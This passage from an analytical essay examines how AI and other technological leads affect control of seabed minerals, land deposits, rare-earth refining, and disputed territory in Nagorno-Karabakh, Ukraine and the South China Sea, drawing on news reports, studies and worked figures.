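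The Authority may yet end this arrangement. It can suspend or terminate a contract if it finds a serious breach, and it is investigating whether NORI and TOML broke theirs, including by passing on survey data. Perera (2026), in *The Ore Without a Common Court*, a personal newsletter, argues that the data matter more now than any cargo because they could speed up a future mine. NORI and TOML took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which issued provisional orders on 18 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) explains that these guide how the Authority should use its powers while the case continues, without deciding who is right.

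### What the collectors have done

Companies have brought nodules up from these depths since the 1970s, long before modern AI.

| Trial | Approximate depth | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean Management Inc., 1978 | 5,200 m | Lifted about 800 tonnes to a ship |
| Patania II, built by the Belgian company GSR, 2021 | 4,500 m | Collected nodules on the seabed but did not lift them to the ship |
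| TMC and the Swiss offshore contractor Allseas, 2022 | 4,300 m | Collected about 4,500 tonnes and lifted more than 3,000 |
| Kaituo 2, built by Shanghai Jiao Tong University, 2024 | 4,100 m | Recovered about 200 kg of mineral samples |

The machines tested in 2021 and 2022 were tracked vehicles that operators steered from a ship through a cable. Patania II came loose from its cable during the trial and sat on the seabed for several days until the crew recovered it. These trials tested pumps, pipes and tracks much more than autonomy.

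The 2022 trial is the strongest evidence that TMC can reach and lift the nodules, but it was very small compared with the company's plans. TMC reported a sustained rate of 86.4 tonnes an hour, and eventually wants to collect 12 million tonnes a year. That would require about 1,370 tonnes an hour of continuous operation, or 16 times the trial rate. At that speed, collecting the entire 2022 cargo would take just over two hours. TMC now plans to start with a simpler, cheaper system and add a second ship later.

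Scientists from universities and museums have mostly measured the damage. A team led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that at least 92% of the sediment stirred up by Patania II stayed within two metres of the seabed, which suggests the cloud spreads less than many people feared. In a study that TMC funded through NORI, researchers from London's Natural History Museum and elsewhere found 37% fewer small animals in the tracks of the 2022 collector.

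AI plays a much larger part in the robots of Impossible Metals, an American start-up. Its vehicle is designed to hover above the seabed, identify nodules with cameras, and use a robotic arm to pick up only those with no visible animals on them. The company has tested prototypes but has not shown that the method works at commercial scale. If an average nodule weighs 150 grams, collecting 12 million tonnes a year means picking up about 2,500 nodules every second. A large fleet might do it, but each vehicle would have to work with little human help, because sound carries too little data through water for a person to steer thousands of arms.

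### Buying ground before others see its value

On land, a company can get exclusive rights to a deposit from the government that owns it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leader in AI might buy the best sites before others see their value.

If everyone thinks an area has a 2% chance of containing a $1 billion deposit, the exploration licence is worth about $20 million. If one company's software correctly puts the chance at 10%, the licence is worth $100 million to that company, and it can offer $25 million without revealing why. Once the company has the licence, the government's own law keeps competitors out of the area. The company loses its information advantage when its drilling rigs attract attention, but by then only the neighbouring licences may be left.

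KoBold Metals, a Californian company founded in 2018, is the best-known attempt at using AI to find mineral deposits. It combines old maps, drilling records and airborne surveys, and its software generates many versions of the underground rock that would fit the data. Geologists then drill where the versions differ most, because a hole there rules out more of them. In January 2025 KoBold raised $537 million, a large sum for an exploration company. Its investors have included a fund founded by Bill Gates.

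KoBold's most famous project is Mingomba, a very rich copper deposit in Zambia. Earlier owners had already drilled it and estimated that it held about 247 million tonnes of ore with 3.6% copper, or roughly nine million tonnes of metal, before KoBold got control by buying a share in 2022. KoBold's software has since helped to choose where to drill. This may have made the deposit quicker and cheaper to map, but nobody can say by how much, because nobody drilled the same ground without the software. Mingomba is therefore weak evidence that AI can find what geologists have missed, although a July 2024 New York Times headline credited AI with helping to find millions of tons of copper there.

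AI contributed even less to KoBold's entry into the Democratic Republic of Congo. The company signed an agreement in July 2025 with the government, which was seeking American support against the M23 rebels. The following month it received seven exploration permits covering more than 1,600 square kilometres. Many of them lie near Manono, a lithium deposit whose value the industry already knew.

The agreement also covered Congo's old geological records, many of which are in a museum near Brussels. KoBold was to digitise them and make them public. The museum was working on digitising them itself and objected to giving one company privileged access. If the records become public, KoBold's rivals could run their own software on them, and KoBold would lose much of the private knowledge that makes early buying profitable. A government that wants competition for its minerals can therefore weaken an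 AI leader by publishing geological records.

### China's processing lead

China has more power over rare earths than KoBold has over copper or lithium, although it has less than half of the world's known reserves. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are essential for the strong magnets in cars, drones and missiles. According to the International Energy Agency, in 2024 China mined about 60% of the rare earths used in magnets, refined about 90% and made more than 90% of the magnets.

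Refining is difficult because the metals are chemically so similar. A plant dissolves the ore in acid and mixes it with a solvent that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour. If each stage increases the ratio between two metals by half, an even mixture needs about 17 perfect stages to reach 99.9% purity. A plant that separates many metals has hundreds of stages, which staff must keep in balance. AI played almost no part in China's lead in refining. Chinese chemists and engineers have improved the process since the 1970s, and state support, low prices and loose environmental rules helped drive competitors out of business.

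Controlling a mine did little to protect others from dependence on China. The Mountain Pass mine in California, once the world's main source of rare earths, reopened under new owners in 2018 and sent most of its output to China for refining until 2025. In Myanmar, the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel group, captured important rare-earth mines in October 2024 and began taxing their output, but nearly all of the ore still went to China.

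China used its position in rare earth refining as leverage in 2025. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Shortages followed within weeks, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago car factory for a week in May. In October China announced that foreign companies would also need its permission to export some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. It planned to review exports for use in advanced chips and military AI case by case, so even the leader in AI could depend on Chinese refineries. After Trump met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States reduced its tariffs and suspended some export controls.

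China won concessions without occupying a foreign mine, but each use of this power gives customers a reason to build their own refineries. After China restricted exports to Japan in 2010, Japan financed the Australian company Lynas and cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. In July 2025 the American defence department agreed to buy a stake in the owner of Mountain Pass and guarantee it a minimum price. To slow the spread of refining abroad, China banned exports of its technology for separating rare earths in December 2023.

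### What the host government can take back

A foreign company's control over a mine also weakens after the company builds it. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Suppose a mine earns $700 million a year and costs $300 million a year to run, and a company needs $250 million a year to justify building it. If the government plans to tax the mine more than $150 million a year, the company won't build it. Once the mine exists, the company does better to stay than to leave as long as it makes any profit, so the government could take almost $400 million a year.

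AI prospecting is especially exposed to this because a company's software is most valuable before anyone knows where the ore is. After drilling, the government can see the results and could invite another company to dig. A refinery, by contrast, needs its operators' skill every day, which is one reason China's position in refining has been harder to take over.

Governments do take mining rights back, though less freely than the law suggests when they need a company's money or skill. Congo withdrew the Australian company AVZ's rights to Manono in 2023 and awarded part of the deposit to a partnership led by the Chinese company Zijin. AVZ went to international arbitration, which may win it compensation but probably won't restore its control of the mine. In 2019 Zambia took Konkola Copper Mines from its majority owner, Vedanta, by having a court appoint a liquidator. But Zambia struggled to finance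 the mines, and in 2024 it returned them to Vedanta in exchange for a promise of about $1 billion in investment.

A host government can restrict mineral supply even when another country leads in processing, as Congo has done with cobalt. Congo mines more than 70% of the world's cobalt. Chinese companies own many of its largest mines, and China refines most of the output. In February 2025 Congo stopped all cobalt exports because prices were too low. In October it replaced the ban with quotas that allow 96,600 tonnes a year in 2026 and 2027, less than half of what it exported in 2024. Chinese owners kept their mines and refineries but could ship only what the Congolese government allowed, and the price of cobalt more than doubled during 2025.

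## Drones, surveillance and artificial islands in disputed territory

Congo can ration its cobalt because its government controls the land around the mines. When two states fight over land, each has to hold it against the other's weapons, and drones increasingly determine who can move there.

### Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020

Nagorno-Karabakh is a mountain region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders whose population was mostly Armenian until 2023. Armenian forces took the region and surrounding districts in a war that ended in 1994. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. According to *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, the fighting ended after 44 days when Moscow brokered a truce under which Armenia conceded large areas of territory and Russia sent some 2,000 peacekeepers.

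Azerbaijan's drones did great damage to heavy equipment. PISM's *The Military Dimension of the Conflict over Nagorno-Karabakh* reports that its Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s destroyed rocket launchers and armoured vehicles and also struck beyond the front lines. Azerbaijan also had Israeli-made Harops, which circle over an area and then dive onto a target. Using photographs and videos, the researcher Stijn Mitzer counted 185 Armenian and 22 Azerbaijani tanks lost. Such counts probably exaggerate the drones' share of the damage, because drones film their own hits and Azerbaijan published the footage, while most artillery strikes are not filmed.

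Azerbaijan still needed soldiers to take the ground. In early November a few hundred of its special forces climbed through wooded hills to Shusha, a town that overlooks the region's capital and its main road to Armenia. They captured it in close fighting, while fog reportedly kept many drones away, and Armenia agreed to the truce within two days. About 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers died in the war. The truce also gave Azerbaijan three districts that its troops had largely not reached, which Armenia gave up because it feared losing more.

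Analysts disagree about how much drones decided the war. European Security & Defence (2021) called it the first modern war "primarily decided by unmanned weapons". Russia Matters described the change as more evolution than revolution, because air power had long devastated ground forces with poor air defences. Calcara, Gilli and Gilli (2021) compared the war with those in Libya and Syria and found that drones did not give attackers the advantage, help weaker sides catch up or replace close combat. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara et al., 2022) adds that drones need expensive equipment and trained operators, and that an enemy can shoot them down or hide from them.

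Azerbaijan could also afford more weapons than Armenia, and its Turkish and Israeli technology was better, according to ECFR's *Military lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh* (2020). A comparison with April 2016 suggests that the drones mattered a good deal. Azerbaijan attacked for four days then with few armed drones, and gained at most about 20 square kilometres. But in 2020 it also fought for much longer, with more troops and open Turkish support. The drones probably made the infantry's advance possible by destroying the tanks and artillery that could have stopped it.

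Very little of this relied on AI. Human operators flew the TB2s remotely and chose their targets, though a Harop can home in on a radar by itself. Azerbaijan's lead came from buying foreign drones that Armenia could not counter. The Moscow Times (2020) warned against applying the lessons carelessly to Russia or China, which have much stronger air defences.

Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in about a day in September 2023. The Russian peacekeepers did not stop it, and more than 100,000 Armenians fled. Azerbaijan needed only to win control, because other governments already recognized its formal sovereignty over the land. Armenia's government has accepted the loss.

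### The kill zone in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine have large numbers of drones, which can find and attack almost anything that moves in the open along a front of about 1,200 km. Soldiers call this area the kill zone. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes a band "about 10 to 20 miles wide on both sides" of the line. The commentator Dmytro Snihirov puts the zone's width at 20 to 40 km or more in Focus' *Килл-зона до 100 километров и роботизация* ("A kill zone of up to 100 kilometres, and robotisation"). Both estimates are rough because the zone has no sharp edge. Even at a total width of only 16 km, it would cover about 19,000 square kilometres.

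Many of the drones still depend on a human pilot. The Irish Times' *‘Whatever Trump and Putin agree, we’ll fight the invaders’* (2026) describes two Ukrainians who hunt Russian drones from a dugout by watching a video feed and do not work at night because they have no night-vision cameras. AI helps mainly at the end of a flight. If jamming cuts the link to the pilot, software can keep the drone on a target the pilot has already chosen.

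In a March 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that automated guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, a pilot needs one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten, though the figures do not come from a controlled trial. Both armies also counter jamming without AI by controlling many drones through fibre-optic cables, which jamming does not affect. Snihirov lists these drones among the main reasons the kill zone has grown.

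Better drone guidance helps the side trying to stop movement. If 20 drones attack a vehicle and each has a 15% chance of hitting it, the vehicle gets through about 4% of the time. If defences stop 18 of the drones, it gets through 72% of the time, but that falls to 6% if AI guidance gives each of the other two a 75% chance of hitting. A lead in attack drones therefore makes the kill zone deadlier. A lead in defences against drones could let an army move again, but neither side has kept a large one.

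### Ground robots

An army needs people or machines on the ground to hold land. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that machines increasingly held Ukraine's front line. Ukrainian units have described several attacks and defences in which robots replaced infantry.

| Date | What the robots did | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Dozens of ground robots and aerial drones attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi | An early experiment in robotic assault |
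| July 2025 | Ground robots and drones attacked a position in the Kharkiv region | Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it took the position and prisoners |
| Reported June 2026 | One armed robot defended a position by remote control | Held for 45 days |
| Reported November 2026 | 28 armed robots attacked Russian lines with no soldiers | Russian drones defeated them |

*Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (Ryan, 2026) describes the Lyptsi case, and *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes the 45-day defence. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) covers the failed assault. Armies and manufacturers have good reason to publicise successes and say nothing about failures, so nobody can work out a success rate from cases like these. The robot that lasted 45 days needed people to control and service it. It could fire at anyone who approached, which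 is closer to denying a position than to controlling the land around it.

In terms of the five steps, robots currently help an army to stay more than to advance, because they have a larger role in keeping soldiers supplied. *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that Ukraine's ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, or about 800 a day, including combat, supply and evacuation. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* reports that one special operations unit used robots to deliver more than 41 tonnes and rescue 45 soldiers over the summer. That is less than half a tonne a day, and the unit did not disclose how many robots it used.

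Ukraine's best-known recent advance combined robots with infantry and other forces. In Operation Vivaldi, near Lyman, Ukrainian troops pushed a Russian army back 12 to 15 km over several months, according to Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026). Ukrainian reports say they regained at least 125 square kilometres. Ryan treats the operation as part of a new kind of land combat, but nobody has shown how much Ukraine would have regained without the robots.

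### How copying produced a stalemate

A new weapon or method in Ukraine rarely gives one side an advantage for long. Russia was first to use fibre-optic drones in large numbers, in 2024, and Ukraine followed within about a year. Soldiers see the enemy's new equipment every day and can take apart whatever lands without exploding. Both armies have also given up massed armoured attacks and now use robots for much of their supply work, according to Snihirov.

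Armies also copy simple methods from their opponents. Russian soldiers began using old gas pipelines to pass beneath the kill zone. Aktuálně.cz's *Ukrajinci se proplížili do ruského týla. Použili známou ruskou taktiku* ("Ukrainians crept into the Russian rear, using a familiar Russian tactic") quotes Ukrainian brigadier general Ihor Obolenskyi as saying that the Russians thought of it first and his side is now catching up. After about six months of fighting underground, Ukrainian troops had regained about 14 km of pipe.

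Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, but its missiles and uncrewed boats sank several Russian warships, and by late 2023 Russia had moved many of the others away from Crimea. Ukraine could then export grain by sea again. It had denied Russia much of the western Black Sea, though its own warships still could not use that sea freely.

Russia's territorial gains have almost stopped. The most widely used figures come from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group that maps the front.

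| Period | Net change in land held by Russia |
|---|---|
| 2024 and 2025 | Gains of hundreds of square kilometres a month |
| Since May 2026 | Average gain of about 10.5 sq km a month |
| October 2026 | Loss of 27 sq km |
| November 2026 | Gain of 20 sq km |

The AFP news agency calculated the longer-term figures from ISW data, and Arab News published them in *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*. The October figure is from Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026*, and the November one is from Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* ("How much territory Russia occupied in November 2026"). At November's pace, Russia would need about 25 years to take another 1% of Ukraine. Ukraine's General Staff claims that more than 68,000 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in November, or about 3,400 for each square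 kilometre gained.

Drones explain only part of the slowdown. Russia was still gaining hundreds of square kilometres a month in 2025, when drones already covered the front. Since then it has recruited fewer soldiers than it needs to replace its losses, Ukraine has struck its supply routes, and SpaceX has cut off its smuggled Starlink terminals. Drones also haven't completely stopped either side from advancing, since Ukraine has regained land and small Russian groups still get through. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reports that, according to ISW, these infiltrations around the town of Dobropillia have not led to lasting control.

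### Why maps and claims are weak evidence

ISW works largely from photographs and videos it can locate, and it leaves out Russian advances it cannot confirm. This makes its map more reliable than either army's statements, but the map can still omit what nobody filmed. A map also divides land between the two sides even where neither can safely use it.

The totals depend heavily on definitions. Russia's net loss in October was 27 square kilometres by ISW's main count, but 76 if the count includes places Russian soldiers had entered without gaining control. Russian soldiers had already infiltrated about 36% of the land Russia seized in November, so some of that month's advance had begun earlier.

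Two summaries of ISW's data seem to conflict. AFP finds a small average Russian gain since May, while *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* ("The Russian army's losses have doubled in a year"; Saillofest, 2026) finds a net Russian loss of about 300 square kilometres between March and November. Both can be right only if Russia lost about 370 square kilometres in March and April, or if the two summaries count infiltrated land differently.

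Maps can also lag behind events. DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, updated its map after a ten-month Ukrainian operation around Oleksandrivka, according to UA.News' *Potencjał ofensywny sił zbrojnych Federacji Rosyjskiej na linii starcia stopniowo maleje* (2026) ("Russia's offensive potential on the line of contact is gradually declining").

The armies' own claims are even less reliable. Moscow said in July that it had captured Kostiantynivka, but the two sides were still fighting there in December. ISW said that Russia had fabricated its claims to have encircled Dobropillia. Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026) ("Russia made a minimal advance in Ukraine in November and lost ground") reports President Zelensky's claim that Ukraine has regained 875 square kilometres and 37 settlements around Oleksandrivka since January. That is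 almost three times Saillofest's net figure for the whole front, though Zelensky was counting only gains in one area. Both governments have a strong motive to exaggerate while the Trump administration is brokering peace talks, because each wants to persuade Washington that it is winning.

### Building ground in the South China Sea

China strengthened its position in the Spratly Islands by building new land rather than fighting over existing land. By the time it occupied its first Spratly reefs in 1988, Vietnam, the Philippines, Taiwan and Malaysia had already taken the best natural islands. China got seven reefs, many of them under water at high tide, and for years kept only small outposts on them.

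China began sending in dredgers in late 2013. A cutter-suction dredger breaks up coral and sand with a rotating head, sucks up the mixture and pumps it through a pipe onto the reef. The water drains away, and crews level the sand and build walls around it. One of the largest ships, the *Tian Jing Hao*, could dig up about 4,500 cubic metres an hour, enough in theory to cover five acres to a depth of five metres in a day.

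China made about 3,000 acres of land on the seven reefs in roughly two years. The US defence department calculated in 2015 that China had created 17 times as much land in 20 months as the other claimants had in 40 years. The lead came from ships, money and construction experience, and modern AI played no part. The episode shows that a late arrival can overtake those that started earlier if it can build much faster.

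Three of the islands now have runways about 3 km long, with hangars, radars and missile shelters. The harbours matter more for everyday control because coast guard ships and the fishing boats of China's maritime militia can refuel and shelter there instead of returning to Hainan, roughly a thousand kilometres away. In 2022 Chinese coast guard ships patrolled near Second Thomas Shoal on 279 days and Scarborough Shoal on 344, according to the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a CSIS project. The initiative counts ships from the signals they broadcast, so it misses any that switch off their transmitters.

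These patrols have made it harder for others to use the sea. The Spanish company Repsol stopped drilling for Vietnam in 2017 and again in 2018 under Chinese pressure. In December 2025, the Philippines said that Chinese water cannon had injured three of its fishermen near Sabina Shoal. But a state with enough ships can keep others out without building an artificial island. China has controlled Scarborough Shoal since a standoff in 2012 and has not built one there.

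### What the islands have not achieved

China has not removed any other claimant from an occupied reef since it began building artificial islands. The Philippines keeps a few marines at Second Thomas Shoal on the *Sierra Madre*, a rusting warship it deliberately ran aground in 1999. The ship lies about 40 km from China's large base at Mischief Reef. In June 2024 Chinese coast guards armed with knives and axes stopped a supply mission, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb. The two governments reached an arrangement the following month, and the Philippines has continued to supply the ship.

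Other countries still use the South China Sea. American warships sail close to the artificial islands, Filipino boats fish in disputed waters, and Malaysia began producing gas in 2024 from a new field inside the area China claims. None of these states accepts China's claim, and a tribunal ruled against much of it in 2016.

Vietnam has copied China's methods. It began large-scale dredging in the Spratlys in 2021, and the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative estimates that by March 2025 it had made about 70% as much artificial land there as China. China therefore had about eight years to finish its bases before a rival began to catch up, but this lead did not stop Vietnam from expanding its own.

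### Uncrewed vessels and AI at sea

There is much less public evidence of uncrewed vessels in the South China Sea than in Ukraine. In April 2025 the Philippine navy said that five underwater drones recovered from the country's waters since 2022 were probably Chinese. That September China displayed large uncrewed submarines at a parade in Beijing, though the display proves little about what they can do at sea. The Philippines has received small uncrewed boats from the United States. These cases show that both sides are interested in using uncrewed vessels to monitor the sea, but not that the vessels have changed who controls any reef.

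AI has a clearer use in finding ships. Fernando Paolo and colleagues (2024) trained software to detect vessels in global satellite images. They compared the results with ships' broadcast positions and found that public tracking systems missed about three quarters of industrial fishing vessels. Since 2023, Canada has given the Philippines access to a satellite system that finds ships that have switched off their transmitters. These tools are cheap compared with a fleet, and a weaker state can buy or borrow them from an ally, so China is unlikely to keep a monopoly on knowing where ships are.

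Since early 2023, the Philippine coast guard has contested China's control in the South China Sea by publishing videos of dangerous encounters and taking journalists on patrol. In August 2025 it filmed a Chinese navy destroyer colliding with a Chinese coast guard ship as they chased a Philippine vessel near Scarborough Shoal, and the footage made the collision hard to deny.

Publicity has helped the Philippines win support from Japan, Australia and the United States. It also leaves a record of protest, which makes it harder for China to claim that the Philippines has acquiesced. But the Philippines chooses what to film and release, and China publishes its own videos blaming the Philippines. Publicity has not made China leave the disputed waters either. In September 2025, China announced a nature reserve at Scarborough Shoal, an administrative act that would imply it already governed the shoal.

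### The five steps compared

| Step | Azerbaijan in Nagorno-Karabakh | Russia in Ukraine | China in the Spratlys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Better drones, more money and Turkish help | Brief advantages that Ukraine copies | Dredgers, shipyards and a large coast guard |
| Reach | Infantry advanced after drones had destroyed heavy weapons | Small groups cross the kill zone at great cost | Easy, since China already had outposts on the reefs |
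| Presence | Troops, then civilian government | About 19% of Ukraine | Seven artificial islands and constant patrols |
| Exclusion | Complete since 2023 | Firm in much of the occupied land, but not near the front | Strong on the islands, partial in the waters around them |
| Acceptance | Yes, including from Armenia | Refused by Ukraine and most other states | Refused by rival claimants |

In 2014 and the first weeks of 2022, before drones made movement near the front so dangerous, Russia took most of the Ukrainian land it now holds. Drones now help it keep that land, because Ukrainian troops have to cross the same dangerous ground to retake it. When both sides' drones make it dangerous to advance, the side that already holds the land tends to keep it. If Armenia and Azerbaijan had had equal drone coverage of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020, Armenia would probably have kept much of it.

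A lead in AI could break such a stalemate if one side's defences stopped nearly all the other's drones while its own still got through. That side would also need troops or robots ready to move in before its rival copied the improvement. In Ukraine, that could mean advancing tens of kilometres within months, much faster than either army has recently managed.

Better technology would not remove the main obstacle to Chinese control in the South China Sea. China has known exactly where the *Sierra Madre* is since 1999 and could sink it in minutes. It has held back largely because the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines, and an attack on the ship could start a war with both countries.
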